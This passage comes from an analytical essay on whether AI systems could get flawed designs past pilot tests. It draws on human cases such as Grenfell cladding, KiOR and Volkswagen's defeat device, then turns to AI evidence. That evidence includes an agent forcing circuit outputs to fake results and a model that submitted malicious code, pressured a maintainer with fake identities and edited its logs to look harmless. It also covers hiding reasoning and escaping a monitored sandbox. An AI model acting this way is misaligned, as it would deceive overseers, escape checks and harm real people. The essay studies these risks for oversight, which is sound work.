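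### Thompson's circuit

Designs can also come to depend on test conditions without anyone intending it. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a search program to evolve a circuit on a chip that software can rewire. The circuit, described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997), had to tell a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one, using at most 100 of the chip's logic cells and no clock. Thompson began with 50 random configurations, scored each on the real chip, and bred the next 50 mainly from the better scorers, with random changes. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit worked without visible error.

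To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson held the outputs of as many cells constant as he could without harming performance. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of those had no connection through which they could have affected the circuit's output. One cell's output wasn't connected to anything, but holding it constant badly damaged performance. He suggests that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, interactions that designers of digital circuits normally try to prevent.

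The circuit worked perfectly across the range of temperatures that occurred during the search, within about 5 degrees of 31°C. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output sometimes flickered to the wrong value. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

Even the scoring formula had needed correcting, because circuits that just copied their input to their output could earn points from small quirks in how the equipment measured the signal. Until he adjusted the formula, the search got stuck on these useless circuits.

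The search had no information about other temperatures or other parts of the chip, so it selected neither for nor against dependence on the conditions it had. Ordinary remedies therefore look promising. After the move, another 100 generations in the new position restored perfect performance. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, though he did not promise that this would work. It would be a weaker defence against a deceptive designer who knew about the ten chips.

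People can also produce hidden flaws through selection. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. Wentworth adds that selection pressure is enough to make large organisations hide problems this way, even when no employee is consciously trying to.

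### Why a harder search gives more false passes

A pass is weaker evidence that a design is sound if the search had to try many candidates to get it. Suppose a test passes every sound design and one in a hundred unsound ones. On an easy problem, where one candidate in ten is sound, testing 1,000 candidates produces 100 sound passes and 9 false ones, so 8% of the passes are false. On a hard problem, where one candidate in 1,000 is sound, testing 1,000 produces one sound pass and about ten false ones, so 91% are false. A search would typically need about nine attempts to find a pass on the easy problem and about 90 on the hard one.

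*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this pattern in programs written by AI. Language models wrote many programs for each of a set of standard problems, and the researchers ran the programs that passed the usual tests through a much fuller set. Problems that took more attempts tended to be harder, and so produced more false passes, programs that passed the usual tests but failed the fuller ones. With a penalty for each false pass, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even ignoring the computing needed to make them.

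Programs that passed the tests were also wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Even with unlimited tries, some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. These models are now long out of date, and Stroebl and colleagues report that most of the effect came from coding problems whose tests were poor. But the arithmetic applies to any search that relies on an imperfect test.

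A search guided by scores, as in the circuit experiment, also selects for designs that suit the peculiarities of the test, because each score depends partly on that fit and partly on how good the design is. Trying more candidates and keeping the top scorer strengthens selection for both. Once the candidates are nearly as good as they can be, higher scores come mostly from a better fit to those peculiarities.

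Better designers should produce fewer accidental false passes, because more of their designs are sound. But the danger from deception probably rises with skill, because a deceptive designer has to predict both the tests and the full-scale behaviour. A record of fewer accidental false passes would therefore not show that the risk of deliberate ones had fallen.

### The limits of testing with honest designers

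Some designs need to be more reliable than any practical test could show, even if everyone involved is honest. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a computer whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. On average, such a computer would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. Engineers who tested 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

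Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini say this is partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. These shared failures weaken the common proposal to have separate teams write several versions and let the versions vote, which relies on them rarely failing together. Just as some inputs are hard for every version, some flaws may be hard for every pilot to catch, which is a good reason to doubt the independence assumed in the table.

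Debugging also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that show up often are removed first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command-and-control program, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

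Bayes' theorem gives the confidence that a failure-free test justifies. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, then after t hours without a failure there is an even chance that it will run for at least another t hours without one. For the same observer, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only a 9% chance of running for 10,000 more. To be much more confident than that, the observer must begin with a strong belief that the program is reliable. For example, someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours beforehand, because the test adds so little evidence.

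Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that people who have seen no failures should put everything they know into their starting probabilities. They warn that a supposedly neutral or cautious starting point can backfire when people use the result to make decisions. When a designer may be deceptive, this means stating a probability of deception and defending it.

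Regulators have partly adapted to these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s barred anyone from assuming that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed greater safety had to have separate safety mechanisms.

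When engineers trust a design beyond what its tests can show, they usually rely on well-understood theory, on small changes to designs that already work, or on the record of the people who made it. The first two help less with a novel design that only an AI system understands. A designer's record is useful but weak evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should estimate the chance of success next time as (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten good designs out of ten would give 11/12, or about 92%. Even that figure assumes the next project is like the previous ones. A deceptive designer who does honest work on ten small projects while waiting for a large one would have the same record.

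## Have people sold designs that passed tests and failed in use?

Companies have sold products on the strength of tests they knew were misleading, with well-documented examples in construction and the car industry. The biofuel company KiOR is a less certain example, because its managers may have been overoptimistic rather than dishonest.

The construction examples come from the public inquiry into the fire that killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, in June 2017. *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), part of the inquiry's final report, covers three manufacturers, Arconic, Kingspan and Celotex.

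### Arconic's cladding panels

The Grenfell Tower fire spread so fast mainly because of the tower's cladding. Each panel had a 3-millimetre core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two thin sheets of aluminium. Arconic made the panels in France and sold them as Reynobond 55 PE. Builders could rivet them flat to a frame or, as at Grenfell, have a fabricator cut and fold them into tray-shaped cassettes that hung on hidden rails.

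In December 2004, Arconic had the CSTB, France's national testing organisation for construction, burn both forms in a standard European fire test. The riveted form (Test 5A) earned class B. The laboratory stopped the test of the cassette form (Test 5B) after 850 seconds because the specimen was giving off more than 400 kilowatts of heat, and gave it no class.

Arconic's staff decided that Test 5B was a freak result. It came from a single specimen, and they had expected cassettes to do better than riveted panels because cassettes had fewer exposed edges. They could have checked this by repeating the test, but they didn't until 2011, when the laboratory again had to stop the test early. The same thing happened in 2013. In the meantime, Arconic told customers that the panel was class B however they mounted it.

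To sell the panel in Britain, Arconic needed a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which assesses building products. In May 2007 the BBA asked for fire data on the standard panel. Claude Wehrle, who worked in technical support for Arconic's sales team, sent it Test 5A as "the fire reaction certificate" for the product. He did not mention Test 5B, although Arconic's contract with the BBA required the company to disclose its test data. The BBA's January 2008 certificate covered both forms without distinguishing between them.

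The BBA could have noticed, because according to the laboratory's report on Test 5A, class B applied only to the riveted form. But the BBA never asked for separate results on cassettes, and its later reviews depended on Arconic to volunteer bad news. In 2011 it confirmed to Arconic that the certificate was still valid, two days after Arconic had heard about the second failed cassette test. During the next review it wrote to Arconic at least twelve times to ask for new information, and in the end relied on public information.

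Even the riveted result may have been unsound. Wehrle told colleagues in 2016 that Arconic had got its class B by "arranging" the system to pass. The Inquiry could not find out what he meant, but noted that the specimen had an air gap of at least 50 millimetres behind it, while later, more realistic tests used 20 millimetres. In 2013 the riveted form earned only class C. In early 2014 Arconic put every version of the panel in class E and told its sales staff to stop using the old class. That April, its British sales representative sent the 2008 certificate to the cladding contractor for Grenfell Tower without comment.

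Arconic argued that a building's designers were responsible for checking that its materials were suitable. Wehrle added that the BBA could have asked for anything else it needed. The Inquiry rejected both arguments, because designers relied on the certificate and the BBA did not know a cassette test existed. It concluded that Arconic had concealed the result deliberately and dishonestly. Arconic's president, Claude Schmidt, accepted that Test 5B would probably have remained secret if the tower had not burned.

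Arconic's deception was the easier kind, in which a designer finds a flaw and doesn't disclose it. The company only needed the certifier not to ask about one result.

### Kingspan's change of foam

English guidance gave builders two main ways to insulate a building more than 18 metres tall. They could use a material of limited combustibility, meaning one that hardly burns, or they could use a combustible material in a wall whose exact combination of parts had passed a large fire test called BS 8414. Kingspan's K15 is a combustible plastic foam, so it needed the second route, and a pass for one wall was not evidence that a different wall would pass.

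In May 2005 the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a British testing laboratory, burned a wall insulated with Kingspan's K15, and the wall passed. Its outer layer was a cement-based board that nobody would have used as cladding on a real building. One of the Kingspan managers involved later called this a pilot test, the first of a planned series. Kingspan hoped the test would justify using K15 behind any cladding that did not burn. The Inquiry thought BRE staff had probably encouraged this hope before the test. BRE never produced a report to support such use, but Kingspan advertised K15 as suitable for tall buildings anyway.

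By September 2006, Kingspan was selling a different foam under the same name. It had changed the gas that expanded the foam and punched small holes in the foil facing. The foil's manufacturer had warned that the holes would make a significant difference in a fire. In December 2007, BRE burned a wall insulated with the new foam. Ivor Meredith, the Kingspan project leader responsible for the tests, reported a "raging inferno" that the laboratory had to stop because it might have set the building alight. Three more walls with the new foam failed in 2008.

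Kingspan's managers correctly argued that these failures alone did not prove the foam was to blame, because the walls also had different frames and outer layers from the 2005 wall. But small laboratory tests in April 2008 indicated that the new foam ignited faster than the old one and gave off about twice as much heat. Kingspan kept selling the new foam on the basis of the old foam's pass.

It misled its partners as well as its customers. A sister company, Kingspan Off-Site, had paid for two of the failed tests and asked why the foam had kept burning for more than 30 minutes after the original flame was gone. A manager helped write an evasive reply, then told a colleague, "I'm spinning so much I'm dizzy".

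Certifiers repeated Kingspan's claims. The BBA's 2008 certificate described the 2005 test, but Kingspan had not told the BBA that the foam in that test was obsolete or that four later tests had failed. In 2009 LABC, which represents local authority building inspectors, issued a certificate that falsely stated K15 could be considered a material of limited combustibility. The surveyor who drafted it had no experience of fire testing and worked mainly from the BBA certificate, a Kingspan brochure and a meeting with Kingspan staff. Both certificates depended on what Kingspan had chosen to disclose, though a customer who saw them might have taken them for independent checks. Once Kingspan had the LABC certificate, a manager ordered an end to fire tests on K15.

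Customers and inspectors kept asking for evidence, so Kingspan started testing again in 2014. A wall failed in January, and another with a modified foam failed in March. In July a wall passed with a further modified foam that Kingspan never put on sale. BRE's report called the foam simply K15. Kingspan used the result to sell its standard foam until October 2020, when it withdrew both this test and the 2005 one.

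Some Kingspan witnesses told the Inquiry that they had thought the old and new foams were similar, or had not known how the marketing department was using the July test. The Inquiry did not believe them. It had their emails, and it had evidence from Meredith, who admitted that Kingspan had misled people on purpose.

### Celotex's second attempt

Celotex, a competitor of Kingspan, was losing sales because it had no insulation for tall buildings. It asked Jonathan Roper, who had joined from university with a business management degree, to find out how Kingspan was selling insulation for them. By November 2013 he had concluded that customers did not understand the rules and that Kingspan was taking advantage of this. He warned his manager that Celotex's foam should not really go behind most cladding, "because in the event of a fire it will burn".

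BRE stopped Celotex's first large test, in February 2014, after 26 minutes, when flames rose over the top of the rig. For a second test in May, Celotex used thicker cladding and added some fire-resistant boards that no ordinary wall would contain, and the wall passed. Celotex renamed an existing foam RS5000 and launched it that August as acceptable for buildings more than 18 metres tall. Most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower was RS5000.

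Celotex warned in its brochures that the result applied only to the components listed, and later cited this warning in its defence. But the list did not include the extra boards, so a builder who followed it exactly would have put up a wall that nobody had tested.

BRE's report did not list the boards either, although one of its photographs showed them. Celotex asked BRE to remove the photograph, but BRE kept it. Two senior BRE employees reviewed the report and failed to notice that the photograph did not match the description. The Inquiry concluded that the technician in charge of the test had known about the boards and had left them out to help Celotex. He denied this. The Inquiry relied on evidence from Roper and a colleague, delivery notes, and a recording from a camera the technician wore on his head.

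NHBC, a large private building inspection firm, was suspicious earlier. In June 2014 it suggested to Celotex that the test wall had been stronger than a normal one, and it later refused to accept the test as evidence for general use. But it didn't know about the boards or the failed first test.

An outside laboratory ran the large fire tests for Arconic, Kingspan and Celotex, but each manufacturer largely chose what to burn and decided which results to tell its customers about. An independent laboratory is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, because it can at best confirm that the specimen passed. Someone else has to confirm that the specimen matches the product.

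### KiOR's 67 gallons

KiOR was founded in Texas in 2007 to turn wood chips into fuel. It scaled up in the usual steps, from a laboratory-sized pilot to a larger demonstration unit and then a commercial plant in Columbus, Mississippi. The chemistry worked at each step, so the important question was how much fuel it could get from each ton of dry wood.

When KiOR went public in 2011, it told investors that its demonstration unit had achieved about 67 gallons per ton. It believed that a standard commercial plant could then make fuel for less than $1.80 a gallon. The offering raised $150 million.

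In September 2016 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued KiOR and its former chief executive, Fred Cannon. Its complaint (SEC, 2016) alleged that the 67-gallon yield figure depended on technology KiOR was still developing. Some internal documents gave typical yields of 44 to 55 gallons, about a fifth to a third lower.

According to the SEC, KiOR had failed to disclose three assumptions. The first concerned the catalyst, the substance that speeds up the reaction. KiOR ran its demonstration unit with a catalyst it had bought, because no other was available in sufficient quantity. It planned to use its own catalyst in its commercial plants, but some internal tests of it had given lower yields.

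KiOR also assumed that its own catalyst would last much longer than the commercial one. It used a replacement rate of 0.83%, although the rate calculated for the demonstration unit in some of its documents was 7%. At a higher rate, the same yield would have cost more.

The third assumption was that KiOR would recover nearly all the fuel-forming chemicals the reaction produced. Some estimates at the time were that 10% to 30% would be lost to water and gas. Losses of that size would by themselves reduce 67 gallons to between 47 and 60, so this assumption might account for much of the gap.

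The Columbus plant never reached 67 gallons per ton of wood. Fehrenbacher (2015) reports in *A Biofuel Dream Gone Bad*, a Fortune investigation, that KiOR's two plants routinely produced between 20 and 40. A plant of the size KiOR had described to investors, using 1,500 tons of wood a day, would make about 100,000 gallons a day at a yield of 67 but 45,000 at a yield of 30. The Columbus plant also had jammed conveyors and blocked cleaning systems, which are common in first-of-a-kind plants, so undisclosed assumptions explain only part of the shortfall. KiOR stopped production within about a year of starting and went bankrupt in November 2014.

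Some KiOR employees had objected. According to court papers that Fehrenbacher describes, the company's chief operating officer told colleagues in the summer of 2011 that they had grossly overstated the yield. He soon resigned, signed a nondisclosure agreement and left with a year's salary. Mark Ross, a chemical engineer who joined in 2013, found a yield of about 22 gallons at Columbus and asked about it so often that colleagues called him "Dr. Doom". KiOR fired him in January 2014, citing a safety violation. His whistleblower complaint to the Department of Labor did not succeed.

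The SEC charged KiOR and Cannon with acting "at least negligently", so it did not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. It alleged that they knew or should have known that investors needed to hear about the assumptions. The next day, the SEC (2016) announced a settlement, subject to court approval. KiOR and Cannon neither admitted nor denied the charges, but accepted a permanent order not to break the same rules again, and Cannon agreed to pay $100,000. KiOR denied any fraud in separate lawsuits by shareholders and the state of Mississippi, which had lent the company $75 million.

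KiOR may therefore have been an honest but overconfident designer, the kind plant owners told RAND they were used to. An investor would have had trouble telling such a designer from a deceptive one. In either case, the useful questions would have been which catalyst was in the unit during the test and how much of the 67 gallons the unit had actually produced.

### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen's diesel cars differ from the other examples because the cars themselves behaved differently during the test. American regulators measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's cars stayed within the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to the lungs, during this test but emitted far more on the road. Software in the engine's control unit detected the test and ran the pollution controls properly only while it lasted,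 so ordinary driving in effect triggered the higher emissions.

In a 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on public roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit in laboratory tests on rollers. The third car, from a different manufacturer, was generally at or below the limit on the road, so the roads or instruments were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results.

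The road tests showed that something was wrong, but not that it was deliberate. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software. When regulators tested the updated cars, emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its next diesel models.

Contag and colleagues later searched about 900 versions of engine-control software (*How They Did It*, 2017). In more than 400 of them, they found a potential defeat device, meaning code that recognises the test and changes the car's behaviour. The code confirmed what the road measurements had suggested, and other researchers have since proposed formal tests for such software. But Contag and colleagues knew roughly what to look for, because the road tests and Volkswagen's admission came first.

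### Who held the evidence?

| Product | What passed or was claimed | What happened in use | Who controlled the test | What the company held back | Main evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arconic panel | Riveted panel, class B | Builders used cassettes | Arconic chose the specimens | Failed cassette test | Arconic's test reports and emails |
| Kingspan K15 | Old foam, then a trial foam | Builders used the standard foam | Kingspan chose the wall and foam | Change of foam, failed tests | Emails and a candid employee |
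| Celotex RS5000 | Wall with extra boards | Builders used walls without them | Celotex chose the wall | Extra boards, failed first test | Two employees, photographs, delivery notes |
| KiOR fuel | 67 gallons per ton | Plants made 20 to 40 | KiOR ran the unit | Three assumptions | Plant output and internal documents |
| Volkswagen diesels | Legal emissions on rollers | Emissions far above the limit | Regulators set a predictable test | Software that recognised the test | Measurements on the road |

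One lesson is that outsiders discover this kind of deception through evidence the designer doesn't control. Volkswagen fits this well, because it could prepare its cars for laboratory tests on rollers but couldn't choose where a university team would drive them. KiOR fits fairly well. It ran its own commercial plant and reported the results, but it couldn't hide for long that it had little fuel to sell.

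The building products are a partial exception, because the most damaging evidence came from the companies themselves. Arconic had commissioned Test 5B, kept the report and written the emails about it. It controlled this evidence for more than a decade, until after the fire. British police used European investigation orders to get documents from its French offices. In February 2018 a BBC journalist gave the BBA test reports from 2013 to 2015 that put the panel in classes C and E. The BBA learned of Test 5B in November 2018, almost 14 years after the test, when it read an expert's report to the Inquiry.

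Evidence that the designer produced can also expose a deception, if someone else can force the designer to hand it over. In Arconic's case, that took a disaster and a criminal investigation.

The BBA could have checked much more cheaply by buying some panels, having them folded into cassettes and sending them to a laboratory itself. It would very probably have found the flaw at the first attempt, because the laboratory that tried to run the standard test on cassettes in 2004, 2011 and 2013 had to stop early every time. A customer could have done the same with Kingspan's foam by testing boards from an ordinary delivery. These deceptions worked because nobody outside the companies chose the samples to be tested.

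That is encouraging, but it limits what these examples can tell us about scale-dependent failures. Arconic's cassettes burned badly on a test rig as well as on a tower, and KiOR's demonstration unit was already falling short before the company built a plant. In both cases, a small test of the right object, honestly reported, would have revealed the problem. Volkswagen is closer to the harder case because repeating the test on rollers would never have revealed the flaw, though testing a single car on a road was enough to find it.

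### The deceptions that nobody has found

The cases described here include only deceptions that came to light, so we can't use them to estimate how often deception succeeds. If Schmidt was right, Arconic's deception would not have come to light without the tower fire.

The long delays suggest that other deceptions are still hidden. If each had a 10% chance of coming to light each year, 59% would still be secret after five years and 23% after 14. The 10% is invented, and the true figure probably varies a great deal between industries. Cars are easy to buy and test, but few people can test someone else's chemical plant.

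Investigators who look for similar cases sometimes find them. Contag and colleagues also found what they identified as a different defeat device in software for a Fiat Chrysler car. After the Grenfell fire, the Inquiry investigated Kingspan, whose foam made up only about 5% of the tower's insulation, and found a deception that had lasted longer than Celotex's.

People who deceive also tend to leave traces outside the product, because they have to tell colleagues what to conceal, often in writing. In 2010 Wehrle emailed colleagues to keep the cassettes' failure to reach class B "VERY CONFIDENTIAL!!!!". Without messages like this, the Inquiry would have found it much harder to tell dishonesty from carelessness, especially as Wehrle declined to give evidence in person.

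Colleagues were a less reliable source of early warnings. Two Kingspan witnesses told the Inquiry that everyone in the company knew it had used a trial foam in its July 2014 test, but Kingspan relied on that test for another six years. At Celotex, a colleague told Roper's successor about the extra boards within weeks after she took over the product, but the brochures she inherited had already gone out without mentioning them. KiOR's critics had left the company or lost their jobs before the SEC brought its case. Most insiders who spoke openly did so under questioning, after the damage had happened.

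An AI designer might leave fewer traces of this kind. If it worked alone, it would not need to explain a deception to anyone, and investigators would have no colleagues to question. They might have a record of its reasoning, possibly more complete than any company's emails, but the record would help only if the AI had written down its real reasons.

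## Can today's AI systems deceive as designers?

Arconic, Kingspan and Celotex had staff who knew their products and the tests, and all three companies stood to gain from a pass. An AI system would need much the same to get a flawed design through a pilot: the skill to design the product, knowledge of the planned tests, a better prediction of full-scale behaviour than its reviewers have, a way to keep the flaw out of the design documents, and a motive.

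How much of each it needs depends on whether it plants a flaw or notices an accidental one and keeps quiet.

| Requirement | To plant a flaw | To keep quiet about one |
|---|---|---|
| Design skill | Enough to control how the design succeeds and fails | Enough to produce a design that people want to build |
| Knowledge of the tests | Every test, including late additions | Whether the planned tests would show this flaw |
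| Prediction of full scale | Accurate, before anyone has built it | Good enough to suspect a problem that reviewers have missed |
| Concealment | A misleading account of the design | An omission |
| Motive | Wanting the design to fail | Wanting the design to pass |

Much of the question of whether AI systems can deceive can be answered without settling the dispute over whether they can "want" or "mean" anything. *AI Deception*, a survey of the field by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), defines deception by its effects. An AI system deceives someone if its output leads them to a belief that differs from the system's own, and they then reasonably act on that belief in a way that serves the system's objectives. By this definition, a system that doesn't know about a flaw isn't deceiving anyone, even if the design fails badly.

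### Most designs still miss their targets

The best recent evidence on skill is *PhysDesignBench*, a set of 26 simulated engineering tasks. Momeni and colleagues tested 11 combinations of model and agent software. None passed more than five tasks, and three tied for first place. To pass, a design had to satisfy every physical rule and reach at least 95% of each performance target. No combination passed more than two of the 16 open-ended tasks.

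Most of the failures look like ordinary incompetence. Of the 176 final designs for the open-ended tasks, 70 were invalid, often because they broke geometric, electrical or physical rules. One agent found an error in its work, calculated the correction, and then continued with the uncorrected version. Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed to check its work adequately in half of its reviewed attempts.

The pass rate may understate the agents' ability. For the open-ended tasks, experts confirmed only that a valid design existed, not that any design could meet every target. GPT-6 Astra matched or beat a fixed reference score on nine of these 16 tasks. Still, an agent that rarely meets its targets in a simulator probably couldn't produce a design that meets them in a pilot and then fails when the agent intends it to. It might be able to notice a flaw that it had introduced by accident.

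### An AI system that approves its own design

The AI Engineer, the AI system that designed the floating wind turbine foundation, did better on a single task. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* reports that its foundation needs 8.1% less steel than TuQiang, a design of the same power that took more than 200 researchers and engineers two years.

The system also does the scale-up itself. It starts from an existing foundation, searches for an efficient layout, and enlarges the result to suit the new turbine. It keeps the vertical dimensions fixed and multiplies the horizontal ones by roughly the square root of the ratio of new power to old, so going from 5 to 20 megawatts would double them. It then adjusts the size so that the platform tilts no more than 5 degrees under the turbine's thrust, and uses simulations to refine the diameter and thickness of the steel parts. It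 does all of this in software, with no physical test at an intermediate size.

A component called the Automated Reviewer then scores the design out of 100. The system keeps searching until a design scores at least 85 overall and at least 60 on each of five measures. The paper describes the reviewer as a faithful predictor of a professional regulator's decisions, but the reviewer is not an independent check.

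One reason is that the reviewer is part of the search, which will tend to find designs that suit the reviewer's blind spots, much as Thompson's evolved circuit came to suit its chip. The reviewer also runs no simulations of its own, so if the figures it gets from the rest of the system are wrong or incomplete, its score will be too. Capacity, steel use and cost make up 70% of that score, and fatigue life makes up 15%. Separate simulations check strength and stability, but the same system sets them up.

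The researchers compared the reviewer's scores for 11 existing wind projects with scores based on published engineering rules. The two sets agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But people had designed those projects without aiming for high scores from the reviewer, so the comparison provides little evidence about how it would score designs from a search that aimed for them.

The approval in principle from the China Classification Society is better evidence, because an outside panel examined the design. The panel asked for clarification three times, and the researchers responded with further analysis and design revisions, which suggests the internal score alone was not enough. The researchers submitted only their highest-scoring design, so nobody knows how often the panel would reject other designs that scored above 85. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, one success in one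 attempt gives an estimated two-thirds probability that the next will succeed.

Nothing suggests that The AI Engineer hid anything. But if a system like it did, its internal reviewer would be poorly placed to notice.

### Predicting what nobody has built

Of the five requirements, the ability to predict full-scale behaviour has the least evidence. The available evidence suggests that AI systems find this hard, as people do. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* acknowledges that breaking waves and similar local effects need tests in a wave basin or extremely expensive simulations. Any claim that the foundation would survive a typhoon would need a full-scale prototype.

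*PhysDesignBench* contains a small example of an honest mistake about scale. An agent calibrated the heating of one part of an optical device in isolation and described the result as exact, but the full device has thirty heated zones that warm one another. An engineer would make the same kind of mistake by testing one battery cell and trusting the result for a whole warehouse. The agent's trial designs failed earlier checks, so Momeni and colleagues could not tell how much the error mattered.

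Success at one size didn't reliably carry over to another either. GPT-6.1 Sol did much better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on a device with four channels, but worse on a version with eight. Each result came from a single run, so the reversal may be due to chance.

A deceptive designer only needs better predictions than its reviewers have. It has little advantage if good simulation software exists, because the reviewers can run it too, or if none exists, because both sides are then guessing. It is more worrying if the designer has learned something about its own design, from theory or from thousands of trial runs, that nobody else has examined. Neither project measured how large that advantage is.

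### Knowing the tests

Knowing the tests is probably the easiest requirement to meet. The rules for floating wind turbines are published, and The AI Engineer uses them as limits in its search. On *PhysDesignBench*, agents got feedback on their trial designs, and GPT-6 Astra submitted about 25 per task on average.

AI systems also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses figures published by the AI company Anthropic from safety tests of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the test transcripts, an automated analysis of the model's internal state found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema points out that these figures don't measure whether treating the situation as a test made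 the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

An AI system that behaves well only during tests has to recognise each test as it happens. An AI designer doesn't need that ability if the flaw in its design depends on size, because such a flaw will stay dormant in any pilot that is small enough. The designer does need to know the test plan in advance, but engineers routinely put that in writing. So the figures on test awareness are only indirect evidence about AI designers, which might deceive testers even if they are poor at recognising tests.

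### Cheating without a plan

AI agents sometimes falsify experiments without any apparent scheme. *DUET* (Smith, Adhikary and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that studies computer chip designs by running experiments on them. One of its tasks was to reproduce a known failure by changing only the circuit's inputs, as a real user would. Instead, the agent sometimes set the circuit's internal signals or outputs directly to the values it was supposed to obtain. This made the failure appear without explaining it.

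Strict instructions stopped some of this, but in the final evaluation the agent still forced the outputs in some cases. Smith and colleagues also found that such agents could accept weak evidence or invent results, and that it helped to ask them to cite the experiment's logs for every claim.

The evaluation covered only ten properties of one simple circuit and used GPT-5, which is now an old model. The behaviour was also fairly crude, since anyone who read the test code could see it. It is closer to a test-optimised design than to a deceptive one. But the agent was in the same position as a developer running its own pilot, and it produced a passing result that meant much less than it appeared to.

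### A real case of sustained deception

More serious evidence comes from a July 2026 cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. The test took place in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers deliberately left the models connected to the internet and turned off some safety filters.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press the person in charge to accept it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that when someone challenged the model, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The person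 in charge rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

During the exercise, the model often wrote in its reasoning that its targets were part of the simulation. To find out how much that belief mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident offline (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They added more and more information to the model's notes indicating that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With about four additions, the model usually agreed, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But with 16 additions, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

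Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. A reviewer who directly asks an AI system whether its design is safe at full scale might therefore get a truthful answer that the design documents omit. But the same system might submit the design anyway, so good answers in an interview are weak evidence of good conduct at work.

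Järviniemi and colleagues also compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that the models gave about whether the target was real. All 15 supported the false belief that it was not, which allowed the attack to continue. The researchers describe this as motivated reasoning.

A designer that reasons like this might convince itself that some difference between the pilot and the full-scale plant doesn't matter, because otherwise its design would have to wait for another test. This would fall somewhere between a simple mistake and plain deception. The designer's documents would contain a confident argument, and there would be no hidden true account for reviewers to uncover.

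### What the documents may leave out

Concealment seems to be getting easier. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties of AI systems that help overseers catch misconduct. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. A designer with this ability could work out some full-scale problems without leaving any trace in its notes.

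Recent models were also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The study has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

In another of the study's experiments, models tried to escape a restricted computing environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it succeeded in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. If the same is true of designs, elaborate deceptions will be easier to catch than simple ones.

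Models' actual conduct has varied. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which its models broke into real companies' systems during tests. It found recklessness and biased reasoning, but no attempt to conceal evidence. But one of Anthropic's monitoring programs, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the most serious incident because the model's false account of its situation was persuasive. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

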